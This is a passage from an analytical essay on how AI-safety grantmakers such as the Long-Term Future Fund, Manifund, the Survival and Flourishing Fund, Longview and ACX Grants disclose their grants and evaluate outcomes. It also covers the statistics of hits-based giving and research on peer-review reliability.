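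Evaluators can also be more frank when their explanations are private. Gleave noted in the May 2021 report that one grantee's earlier papers in another field had received only six citations. That detail is helpful to donors, but unpleasant for a grantee to see published while looking for a job. A manager who knows that the grantee will read the draft may leave such details out.

However, secrecy also hides conflicts of interest. If a fund makes an anonymous grant to a manager's close friend, outsiders won't know to ask whether the manager stayed out of the decision. One commenter argued that incomplete disclosure was acceptable only with clear, published limits. Another thought EA Funds should at least promise never to make secret grants to other projects within Effective Ventures, since donors couldn't tell from the database how many such grants it had made, if any. After FTX collapsed,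 readers returned to the 2021 announcement to ask whether EA Funds still expected the public to trust organisations that didn't say where their money went.

A fund could partly address this by letting one trusted outsider read the full list of grants and confirm that the managers had followed their own conflict-of-interest rules. This would take perhaps a few days a year, and the fund wouldn't have to publish any grantee's name.

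### Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview

Manifund is the most open of the main small funders. Anyone can comment on its public proposals, so people can debate a project before it is funded. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million by 22 regrantors, with the reasoning behind them. Readers can look up everything a particular regrantor has funded. But people who need privacy have to apply elsewhere. Commenters may also soften their criticism because the applicant can read it and they might meet at a conference.

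The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amounts it recommends but not its reasons. For each organisation, its 2025 list shows the recommended amount, the charity that receives the money and a purpose, which is usually just "General support". The list also breaks the amount down by panel of evaluators, which can show that the panels valued an organisation very differently. The three evaluators on the "Freedom Track" accounted for $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the six on the main track accounted for the other $46,000.

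The same list shows where the final recommendation was lower than the amount already promised. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received a speculation grant of $235,000 before the round ended, but the evaluators' final recommendation was $85,000. Few funders publish figures that suggest they may have paid too much. The fund is less open about its evaluators. Three of the twelve chose to remain anonymous, so readers can't check whether they have ties to the organisations they favoured.

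Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, keeps most of its reporting private. People who give more than $100,000 can use its private funds, including one for AI and one for "digital sentience", the possibility that AI systems have experiences. Longview sends reports on these funds directly to donors, which it says lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, that fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, and Longview will share its first report on them with people considering a gift of more than $100,000.

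The Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview's fund for smaller donors, published an annual report. In 2025 it made six grants and received $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $690 each. That income was equal to about 3% of the more than $50 million Longview directed that year. Longview has now closed the fund to new donations. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) explains that running a public fund well takes sustained attention and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. Longview plans to publish a final grant report later this year.

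When a fund keeps its reports private, outsiders have to argue about what it will probably do. In an online discussion of Longview's funds, one commenter declined to endorse the digital sentience fund because they expected it to pay for unfocused work. The fund's manager replied by describing its aims, and the commenter then admitted that they didn't know of any great opportunity the manager was missing. A list of the fund's grants might have settled more than the exchange did.

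Lightcone Commons also gives most of its information to funders. According to its *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*, funders can see almost every evaluation before committing money, while the public gets a report on the finished round.

A funder can also explain a grant in a short paragraph, as Founders Pledge, which advises donors as well as making grants, did for its $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition. The same AI model can get different scores on the same test because researchers don't record the conditions, so the coalition built a common format for results, and the grant pays for a public dashboard that uses it. A manager could write that explanation in ten minutes, and it makes the case for the grant clearly, but a paragraph this short seldom has room for the doubts that made Habryka's write-ups unusual.

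Nearly all of this falls short of the standard set by the Foundation Practice Rating, which scores UK foundations. When it assesses whether a funder analyses its own effectiveness, it gives no credit for a breakdown of where the money went, however complete. *What we mean by feedback from grantees* (2025) explains that the funder needs to provide evidence of how well it does its job as a funder, the full results of a systematic survey of grantees, and firm commitments to act on those results.

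### What TAIF has promised

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) in August 2026, it promised to publish more than the LTFF had. TAIF will list its public grants in the existing database. Its quarterly reports will break grants down by subject and size, assess impact, and give the reasons for a representative selection of grants.

TAIF will keep a grant out of the database when it and the grantee agree that the work shouldn't be public. This sounds stricter than the 2021 policy, under which grantees could decline a report. Private grants will still count towards the totals in the quarterly reports, which is close to what the LTFF's reader suggested in 2021. But totals protect people only when they cover several grants. If TAIF makes one private grant in a quarter and reports the total for private grants separately, everyone will know that grant's exact size. A small fund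 may need to combine several quarters or use very broad categories.

TAIF promised its first report before the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared as of December 5. EA Funds has asked people to judge TAIF by these reports rather than by its launch announcement. TAIF has also agreed to an evaluation in early 2027 by Giving What We Can, which will read the reports. Giving What We Can wrote in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it could not rely on its earlier assessment of the LTFF to judge a new team.

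## What became of the projects that were funded?

TAIF has promised to assess the impact of its grants, something the LTFF seldom did publicly. The broadest published review of the LTFF's results covers 23 of its more than 820 grants. Other funders have reported on their own grants, mostly by describing successes or asking grantees how things went.

### The LTFF's grants of 2018 and 2019

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere reviewed the grants from the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, leaving out five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each grant on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong (a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers) and judged the project by what turned up, partly to see how much an outsider could learn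 with so little effort.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| About as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
| Somewhat disappointing | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | $803,650 | 100% | 100% |

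Eleven of the 23 projects in the table, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, which is higher than the 30% to 40% success rate Sempere described. Those 11 projects received 41% of the money. Sempere had very little information about six other projects, whose grants included some of the most expensive and averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest. If all six succeeded too, the success rate would be 74%.

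After following up on some projects that had left no trace online, Sempere concluded that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to recognise. Sempere had at first assumed that such projects had failed. Vyacheslav Matyuhin, one of the grantees who replied, had received $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rational thinking and effective altruism. Matyuhin said the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere, who is not Russian, found this hard to check but judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

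In the discussion of the review, Sempere explained that "expected" meant judging each project by its own aims, which varied a lot. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* describes a grant to Ought, a nonprofit trying to put ideas from alignment research into practice. One purpose was to make Ought less dependent on the two sources that supplied almost all its money, and the grant itself did that to some extent. A research grant, by contrast, might have to change how a whole field thinks before it meets its aims. The categories therefore don't measure how much good each grant did, and a single project could have produced nearly all the value.

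Sempere wrote a verdict on every project he reviewed but published only two, and showed the rest to some of the LTFF's managers. The verdicts were speculative, and a wrong one could harm a grantee disproportionately. Even a correct one might distress a researcher who had taken a sensible risk and produced nothing. Withholding them was considerate, but readers can't check whether they would have called the same projects successful.

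Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better than the rest. But a fund that waited for people to prove themselves through unpaid work would favour applicants who can afford to do it.

Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought so many successes meant the fund was taking too little. It's impossible to tell from the figures who was right, because a fund that relies on a few large successes needs to know how large its best one was. Sempere's top category groups projects that did slightly better than expected with any that did a hundred times better. The fund had also changed so much by 2021 that even a precise answer might have been little help in judging its later grants.

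### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022, the LTFF gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. The game was for the general public and people working in science and engineering.

Nearly two years later, *Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024) found no mention of such a game except on EA Funds' own website. Lone Pine had released one game, the city-building simulator NewCity, in 2020. It had since stopped developing the game and published the source code.

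Nicolae argued that the new game would have been a poor use of money even if the company had finished it. Robert Miles had already explained the stop button problem clearly in two videos in 2017, and by Nicolae's estimate $100,000 could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children. Nicolae also reported finding many other disappointing grants, often worse ones. These went to digital creators who produced almost nothing, people who wanted to change careers, and independent researchers who hadn't published a paper. Nicolae described only the Lone Pine grant in detail because the recipient was a company rather than an individual.

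The comparison with children's lives is unfair to the fund's managers, who had promised donors they would spend the money on the long-term future and couldn't have given it to a health charity. But the comparison is reasonable for a donor deciding whether to give to the LTFF at all.

Oliver Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, replied under *Review of Past Grants* that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He still thought games were a promising way to explain safety ideas. He pointed out that $100,000 pays for only about two to five months of a competent software engineer's time, and that most software start-ups don't produce much either. He had recommended the grant at the height of the FTX boom, when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find.

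Caleb Parikh was less keen on the idea itself. He had concluded from grantees' progress reports that speculative advocacy of this kind rarely works, although the fund hadn't paid for much of it. He said LTFF grantees signed an agreement on how they would use the money and sent in a progress report every six months. The fund had paid Lone Pine without tying the payments to results. Parikh thought paying in stages might have been better, but agreeing on the criteria for each stage could easily double the time a manager spent on an application.

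The fund's agreements often allowed it to recover money if progress was unsatisfactory. Parikh was nervous about using that power unless both sides had agreed in advance on what counted as satisfactory progress. He believed that Lone Pine had put in the hours it promised, and said he would have been much more inclined to ask for the money back if it hadn't.

Linchuan Zhang answered Nicolae's complaint that donors expected rigour comparable to GiveWell's. The LTFF's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was more than $5 million. Zhang guessed that GiveWell put over 100 times as much effort into each grant, and apologised if the LTFF had ever given a different impression. The LTFF saw its job as providing seed money for unproven projects that larger funders could support later. Habryka told anyone who wanted GiveWell's level of rigour not to give to the LTFF.

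Zhang's answer is a good reason not to expect a long investigation before a $40,000 grant, but a weaker reason not to check afterwards, because finding out whether a game exists takes a few minutes.

Even a finished game might have been hard to judge. One game discussed in the replies, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips, drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. Someone who worked for the LTFF knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety because of it. Habryka knew several people who said they had learned safety ideas from it, and guessed that this would have been worth more than $100,000. Another commenter thought that playing it had made *Superintelligence* easier to understand when they read it 6 to 12 months later. The book persuaded them to make AI risk a priority.

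### How much can one failed grant show?

The Lone Pine grant was one of 327 that the LTFF paid between January 2022 and April 2023, and it made up about 0.8% of the $12.16 million that Bergal and colleagues report for that period. If a tenth of those grants had achieved nothing, a critic would have had about 33 failures to choose from, or about 160 if half had. A determined critic would find a bad example in either case, so finding one doesn't show how often the LTFF's grants failed.

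A hits-based fund also expects failures, and EA Funds warns donors to TAIF that most grants will return little or nothing. To judge whether the occasional big successes make up for the rest, donors need to know how much those successes achieved, which they can't learn from a list of failures.

But one commenter on *Review of Past Grants* made a distinction that weakens this defence. A fund may reasonably bet on a game even though nobody can predict whether it will change how people think about AI, but the fund can much more easily control whether the game gets made. It can ask for a prototype, or hold back half the money until it sees one, without losing the chance of a large success.

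If the additional work had taken Habryka five hours, it would have cost about $300 at the roughly $60 an hour that EA Funds offered its managers. Holding back $50,000 would then have been worthwhile even with only a 1% chance of saving that money. In mid-2022, however, the fund was shorter of evaluators' time than of money, so spending those five hours might have kept it from deciding on another application.

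The failure also doesn't prove that the managers chose the company carelessly. Lone Pine had already released a game, and Sempere found that kind of experience among the more successful grantees.

Nicolae's claim about numerous other cases would be much more damaging if it were true. Parikh asked for the list so that he could compare it with the fund's internal progress reports. He agreed that the Long-Term Future Fund should publish more reviews of its grants. It had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results, and Parikh suspected that a better attempt should be a priority for the rest of 2024. The fund included no such review in its closing announcement two years later, and it doesn't seem to have published a survey of its grantees. The progress reports could have shown how typical Lone Pine was, though grantees hoping for another grant had a reason to make them sound positive.

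The commenter who distinguished the two risks wanted a sample of grants chosen to favour neither side. Another suggested automatically sending every grantee a form with their original promises and a question about how well they had done, with random checks to keep the answers honest. This would have cost little and shown more about how the grants turned out than Nicolae's example or the managers' explanations could.

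### How much credit does the LTFF deserve for Robert Miles?

The ARM Fund credits Miles with bringing accurate messages about AI risk to hundreds of thousands of new people. Sempere rated one of the LTFF's grants to Miles, for $39,000, as more successful than expected. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views when the LTFF made the grant. The nine he released over the next two years averaged 107,000.

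Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming a similar grant each year and giving the LTFF credit for every view. But Miles was making videos before the grant, had about $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters, and probably earned something from advertising. If the fund gets credit for only about a quarter of the views, the cost rises to 30 cents a view, which Sempere thought would still be cheap.

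Whether 30 cents a view is cheap depends on what the viewers did next. If one view in 100,000 produced a new AI safety researcher, each researcher would have cost $30,000, which is a bargain. If it took a million views, each would have cost $300,000. In the discussion of the video game, one commenter knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos. This is encouraging, but nobody has published a count, and some of those people might have entered the field anyway.

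The case for crediting the LTFF is still stronger than usual, because other funders were sceptical of this kind of work at the time. Miles would probably have continued on a smaller scale for a while without the LTFF, so the fund can take credit only for the channel's growth.

The LTFF also highlighted some grants with "outstanding outcomes" on its website. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, reproduces several of them. One grant paid for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, another for a year of videos and podcasts, and a third for starting an organisation to assess cybersecurity and alignment risks. A fourth supported part-time work on a paper about access to computing power. The descriptions give each grant's purpose but omit the outcome that made it outstanding.

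### Manifund's bet on Timaeus

Manifund reports on its results more often than the LTFF did, but it also chooses which grants to discuss. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) covers some regrantors' grants that Manifund thought were great and others that weren't such good fits. Jesse Richardson's draft of that review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, explains that Manifund looks for young projects that need money quickly, projects that Open Philanthropy might miss, and chances to use a regrantor's particular expertise. A grant can meet all of these sensible criteria and still achieve nothing.

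Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models develop during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, which let it get started. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, an organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* estimates what the early donation was worth by treating Timaeus like a start-up and its donors like investors. About half of Resolution's founding team seemed to come from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. To be conservative, Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million. That is about 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 was worth $7.6 million, more than the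 $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for its whole regranting programme to date.

The answer depends heavily on the 20% figure. At 50%, the stake would be worth about $19 million. Below about 14%, it would no longer cover the programme's budget. Manifund says it doesn't know the right figure.

The comparison with a start-up is a bigger problem, because an investor can sell a share in a company that has become valuable, whereas the $160 million is money Coefficient Giving is spending, not a benefit Resolution has already produced. It shows that a large, well-informed funder has high hopes for the team. If the research produces nothing useful, the early donors will have helped start a project that wasted a great deal of money.

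The regrantors may also deserve less credit than their share of the 2023 money suggests. Manifund acknowledges that they weren't Timaeus's biggest funders. They were the first, which let the group start months earlier. If there was a two-in-three chance that someone else would have funded Timaeus soon afterwards, the $7.6 million falls to about $2.5 million, or half the programme's budget. That could still be an excellent return on $143,000, but it is less than the total of Manifund's other grants.

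Early donors can help with more than money. Manifund thinks that public comments by two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several people who received early grants, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, later became regrantors themselves.

Later funding is a doubtful measure of a grant's success because early donors can influence later ones. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor reports being the first donor to nearly all of their grants, most of which later attracted significant money from others. The main exception was ChinaTalk, which received the largest share of the regrantor's budget. The regrantor took the later funding as evidence that others valued their judgement, but other regrantors had left comments agreeing with their reasoning or deferring to it. If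 later donors gave because the first one had, their money is evidence of the regrantor's persuasiveness rather than the projects' quality.

*Regranting in 2026* argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the programme's value. That is correct in principle, since one large enough success can outweigh hundreds of failures. But a success has to be judged by what the project achieved, and Manifund has mostly shown that its best grantees were good at raising money. Manifund's public list of grants doesn't include their results, so readers can't work out how the typical project did.

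### Astral Codex Ten's AI grants

Scott Alexander was more systematic and asked all his grantees for news. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022), first-round grantees rated their own progress after about a year from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected", and the average was 6.5. Alexander thought they might have been too modest when they applied, might be exaggerating now, or might really have done better than expected. One reason they may have done better is that several had since received much larger grants from FTX's Future Fund.

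A good rating after one year didn't guarantee that a project would continue. A team building software to check the designs of drug trials gave itself 10 out of 10 in 2022. Then GPT-4 appeared, and the team dropped the project to work on AI safety. Two of its members later researched the inner workings of language models at Anthropic. Alexander almost always approves when grantees move to AI safety, but he wondered what the original project might have achieved.

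In June 2025 Alexander published Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, which covers this round and a second one from early 2024. Of its 73 entries, which span many subjects, at least 17 had no new reply from the grantee, perhaps partly because many of his emails went to spam. The AI projects are in the table.

| What the grant supported | What Alexander could report in 2025 |
|---|---|
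| A student's interviews for professorships | The student got a post and leads AI safety research at a good university |
| Luca De Leo's start in AI safety research | De Leo runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires |
| Good Ancestors, which lobbies the Australian government | It gave evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate |
| The Tarbell Fellowship for AI journalists | Seven fellows had finished, but Alexander couldn't find the particular programme he had funded |
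| A workshop on a theoretical idea in AI safety | The workshop took place and produced a write-up |
| Apart Research, which trains new safety researchers | It was still running, but seemed to need money urgently |

At least five of the six delivered roughly what they had promised, a better record than Sempere found at the LTFF. But Alexander got no reply from De Leo, Tarbell or Apart, and relied on what they had made public. Holding a workshop or staying open is also an easier goal to meet than improving AI safety. The student received money to travel to a long round of interviews, but a candidate good enough for a top university might have found another way to pay for it. De Leo gave his own grant far more credit, and was 90% sure in 2022 that applying for it would be the most important thing he ever did.

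Alexander was most impressed by Good Ancestors, which he had funded in both rounds. It was the only nonprofit to give oral evidence to the Senate inquiry, alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook. He credited it with getting Australia to sign an international declaration on AI safety, and thought its work did much to justify the roughly $3 million he had given out across both rounds.

Alexander was careful about this conclusion, because lobbyists are good at sounding successful and politicians are good at making visitors feel heard. Some other grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention away from more effective ones. The Senate testimony is on record, but Alexander can only guess how far it changed Australian policy. He estimates that the government went from a middling outcome to a slightly better one.

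Astral Codex Ten also includes a rough calculation of whether the programme was worth the money. Start-ups that grew out of the grants were worth perhaps $50 million, and an early investor would typically have owned about 5% of that, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to such start-ups, so if the charitable projects did equally well, an equivalent stake in them would be worth another $10 million. Alexander called this a sanity check and not a real number. The calculation doesn't measure how well the charitable projects did, which is what a donor would most like to know.

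He also found, to his disappointment, that people with impressive credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. This fits Sempere's observation about experience. But well-credentialed applicants can often find money elsewhere, so a fund that backs more of them may report more successes while making less difference.

### The reviews compared

These reviewers defined success so differently that their figures can't show which funder chose better.

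| Review | Who did it | Were grantees contacted? | Success rate reported | What was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, 2021 | An outside researcher | Some | 30–40% in the text; 48% of grants by the review's own figures | Nearly all individual verdicts; five grants with possible conflicts of interest |
| Nicolae, 2024 | An outside critic | No contact mentioned | None; one failed grant | Details of the other disappointing grants; any successes |
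| Astral Codex Ten, 2022 | The funder | Yes | Average self-rating of 6.5 out of 10 | Progress that grantees wanted to keep private |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | The funder | Yes, but at least 17 of 73 entries had no new reply | None overall | Some confidential results; most long-term effects |
| Manifund on Timaeus | The funder | Not stated | A 53-fold return on one grant | What the research achieved; the rest of the portfolio |
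| *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* | The grantmaker | Not stated | "Most" projects later raised significant money | Whether those projects achieved their aims |

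## Why is it hard to tell whether a safety grant succeeded?

A reviewer can usually find out whether a grantee finished a paper or a video game. Donors to these funds are paying to make an AI catastrophe less likely, and it is much harder to tell whether the work did that, even with every progress report and plenty of time.

### Nobody can observe a reduction in risk

Suppose the software engineer's six months of alignment research reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.999%. If no catastrophe happens, there probably wouldn't have been one anyway, and if one does happen, the research may still have been worth paying for. The funder can't observe what would have happened without the research, whereas a health charity can compare villages that received mosquito nets with villages that didn't.

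Funders therefore have to rely on arguments, and people who want the same thing can disagree about basic questions. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) is a debate about which of the two deserves more money and effort. Herd and cousin_it exchanged statements in private, revising them until both were ready to publish, and each persuaded the other on many points. But a fund manager can't hold a long debate about every application. A manager who favours slowing AI down may count a well-attended protest as a success, while a colleague who favours alignment research may think it wasted the money. They have no agreed way to compare a month's delay with a good research paper.

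Waiting for results doesn't help much either. A stipend for a student of AI governance in 2022 may matter mainly because of a law the student helps draft in 2030, and by then the manager who chose the student will probably have left the fund. AI also changes so quickly that a technique for making one generation of models safer may be obsolete before anyone knows whether it worked.

### What would have happened anyway, and who gets the credit

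Suppose the engineer writes a useful paper. Without the grant, there might have been a 50% chance that another funder would have paid for it a few months later, and a 20% chance that the engineer would have lived on savings and written it anyway. The fund's counterfactual impact is then about 30% of the paper's value, plus any benefit from having it sooner. But these percentages are guesses, and an engineer who wants a second grant has a reason to say that the first was essential.

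It is also hard to tell whether a whole field would have grown without safety funding. In an online discussion of research into the inner workings of AI models, a critic pointed out that AI companies have commercial reasons to understand their products. If they would have done the research anyway, the safety community's early money made less difference than the size of the field suggests.

Credit is even harder to assign when several funders pay. Suppose a project needs $90,000 to start and three funders give $30,000 each. Each can truthfully tell its donors that the project would not have happened without its money, so one project can appear as a full success in three reports. If a fourth funder had given $30,000, the project could have started even if any one of the four had dropped out, so by the same test none of them could claim credit.

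The Shapley value, a fairer method from game theory, averages each funder's contribution over every order in which the funders could have joined. It gives each funder a third of the credit in the first case and a quarter in the second. But it requires an estimate of what the project would have achieved with less money. If that estimate considers only money, a funder that spent weeks investigating gets no more credit than one that copied its decision.

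### Harms and failures that leave no record

Suppose a grant pays for an overconfident campaigner to meet a legislator, who listens politely but then declines to meet the next three groups that ask to talk about AI safety. Those groups never learn why, and the fund reports a successful meeting. Similarly, if a safety paper gives someone at an AI company an idea for training more powerful models faster, that person has no reason to tell the funder.

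Failed projects are also easy to miss. Grantees with good results will want to publish them and mention them in their next application, while someone who lost interest and went back to an ordinary job has nothing to announce. Suppose 40 of a fund's 100 grants succeed, and the fund surveys all the grantees. If 90% of the successful grantees reply but only 30% of the others do, the fund gets 36 reports of success and 18 of failure, so its success rate appears to be 67% instead of 40%.

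Successes can also go unreported. Caleb Parikh regretted that the LTFF's notable grants for advocacy were private, so nobody could use them to defend the fund's record. Leaving out results can therefore make a funder look worse, though it probably makes the funder look better more often than not.

### How little 20 grants can show

Under hits-based giving, a short record is almost useless for judging how well a fund chooses grants. Suppose one grant in 50 is a major success. The chance that a fund has no major successes after 20 grants is then 0.98^20, or about 67%. For a fund that chooses twice as well, with one major success in 25, the chance is still 44%. If a donor initially thought a fund was equally likely to be either kind, seeing no major successes in 20 grants should raise the chance that it is the worse one only from 50% to 60%.

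Comparing the two funds directly doesn't help much. After 20 grants each, the better fund has more major successes only 43% of the time. They tie 40% of the time, and the worse fund is ahead the other 17% of the time. After 200 grants each, the better fund is ahead about 85% of the time. But a fund that makes 20 grants a year needs a decade to reach 200, and by then other people may be choosing the grants. The LTFF made more than enough grants for such a comparison, but nobody has published a count of its major successes.

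In these figures, every grant is either a major success or worthless. Real projects vary in how useful they are, and a fund that finds great projects will usually find some fairly good ones too. So a fund whose 20 grants produced nothing even moderately useful is more worrying than one that only lacks a famous success.

### Good decisions with bad results

A review that considers only results can praise a manager for a careless grant and blame another for a well-judged one. Suppose one manager funds a student as a favour to a friend, without reading the proposal, and the student happens to write an important paper. Another manager investigates a project carefully, correctly concludes that it has a one in ten chance of a large success, and funds it, but the project fails.

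To judge the decision, a reviewer needs to know what the manager believed at the time. Memory is unreliable because people who know how something turned out tend to think they expected it. A forecast written before the fund pays the grant solves this problem.

In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, a manager said the fund had not historically made such forecasts. The manager thought they might make sense for some larger grants, when the main uncertainties were easy to define. The fund's scores mostly tracked the funding bar, so they could not replace forecasts of outcomes.

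For the engineer's grant, a manager might predict a 70% chance of a public write-up within a year and a 5% chance that another research group builds on it. Twenty forecasts of 5% would reveal little, for the same reason that 20 grants reveal little about major successes. Twenty forecasts of 70% are more useful because, if the manager is right about the odds and the projects are independent, about 14 should come true, and the chance that eight or fewer do is only about 0.5%. A fund can therefore discover within a year or two that a manager is badly overconfident.

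At ten minutes per grant, this would take just over three hours for 20 grants. It would not show whether the write-ups mattered, because a manager could correctly predict everyone who will publish and still be wrong about which research reduces risk.

Other kinds of funders have also paid more attention to results than to decisions. In *The Unfinished Work of Choosing Well* (2026), Brown cites a survey of foundations in which "learning" appeared in nearly two thirds of evaluation staff's job titles in 2023, up from a fifth in 2015. Brown welcomes this but thinks philanthropy still needs to focus more on how funders make judgements.

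### Was interpretability research worth it?

Experts can know how a line of research turned out and still disagree about whether it was a good use of money. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI models compute their answers, is a recent example. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to the introduction to Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda, who works on it at Google DeepMind. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that it received tens of millions of dollars. The LTFF funded some of this work, including the research on sparse autoencoders that Zhang praised.

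In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun wished safety researchers were more ambitious and thanked those whose ambitious projects had not worked out, including people whose failure may have looked obvious to others from the start, as long as the work was unlikely to do active harm. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he was glad people had tried the Alignment Research Center's ambitious research, given what they knew at the time. But he thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been pretty bad for the field overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something else. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. He wished researchers had turned to practical problems earlier, or had been much more careful when claiming progress towards their ambitious goals.

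Shlegeris's main objection would still apply even if every interpretability grant had produced the promised paper. The objection depends on what hundreds of people would have done otherwise, which nobody observed. Some might have done more useful safety research, but others may have come to AI safety only because interpretability interested them.

The argument goes back to at least 2023, when Shlegeris and Nanda both took part in a dialogue called *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* One sceptic in it argued that existing work explained too little of what models do to be useful, but admitted that it is hard to be very confident a new field won't work. After more than two years of further results, the two sides still disagreed, although the defenders had changed their plans. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from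 ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems directly. Nanda had come to expect a high chance of a moderately important result instead of a low chance of an enormous one. The team thereby accepted part of the critics' case, but not that the earlier work was a mistake.

Others defend interpretability more strongly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it is overridingly important to understand how models think, and points out that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could do it. Even partial progress is impressive by that standard. Amodei acknowledges that his experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his account. In the discussion of the Google DeepMind team's announcement, one commenter named interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good. The commenter was unsure whether governance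 work did good or harm in almost every case.

Astral Codex Ten describes the field's reputation as rising, falling and now rising again. The same LTFF grant could therefore look like a success in one year's review and a disappointment in the next, even if the grantee's work hadn't changed.

### Can reviewers predict which projects will succeed?

Research on science funding suggests that experts also disagree before a project starts. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality, and scores depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal. However, all 25 projects had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing applications that were all fairly good.

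*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than differences in how reviewers judge them. A single reviewer's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the four funders. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises it. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.25, it takes three reviewers to reach 0.5 and nine to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. The LTFF at times relied on one manager and a quick check by the chair.

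Picking better reviewers might not reduce this disagreement. Reviewers whom the Norwegian funders had chosen for their expertise disagreed about 15% more than average, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to disagree less. Reviewers who had to assess an application in depth disagreed slightly less. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from the stable habits of particular reviewers, so removing a few eccentric scorers would change little.

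Some studies are more favourable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015) reports high agreement among the experts who assessed proposals for a European Union research programme, perhaps partly because the proposals were so good. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of those with the best scores.

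Agreement among reviewers is useful only if the reviewers are right. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with the papers that followed. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The scores were especially good at identifying the most influential research.

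*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the range in which funding decisions are now hardest. Within that range, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If you took one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

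The two results are compatible. A weak pattern can be clear across 100,000 grants but hardly help a funder choose between two good applications. Both teams found that the very best scores carried some information. Fang and colleagues found that grants in the top 2% earned significantly more citations than the rest, but that differences between the 3rd and 20th percentiles meant very little. They suggested that reviewers could pick out the best fifth of applications and then fund some of those at random. A small fund that chose at random among applications near its funding bar would save evaluators' time. It could also compare the applicants it funded with equally promising ones it turned down, and so get better evidence of its counterfactual impact.

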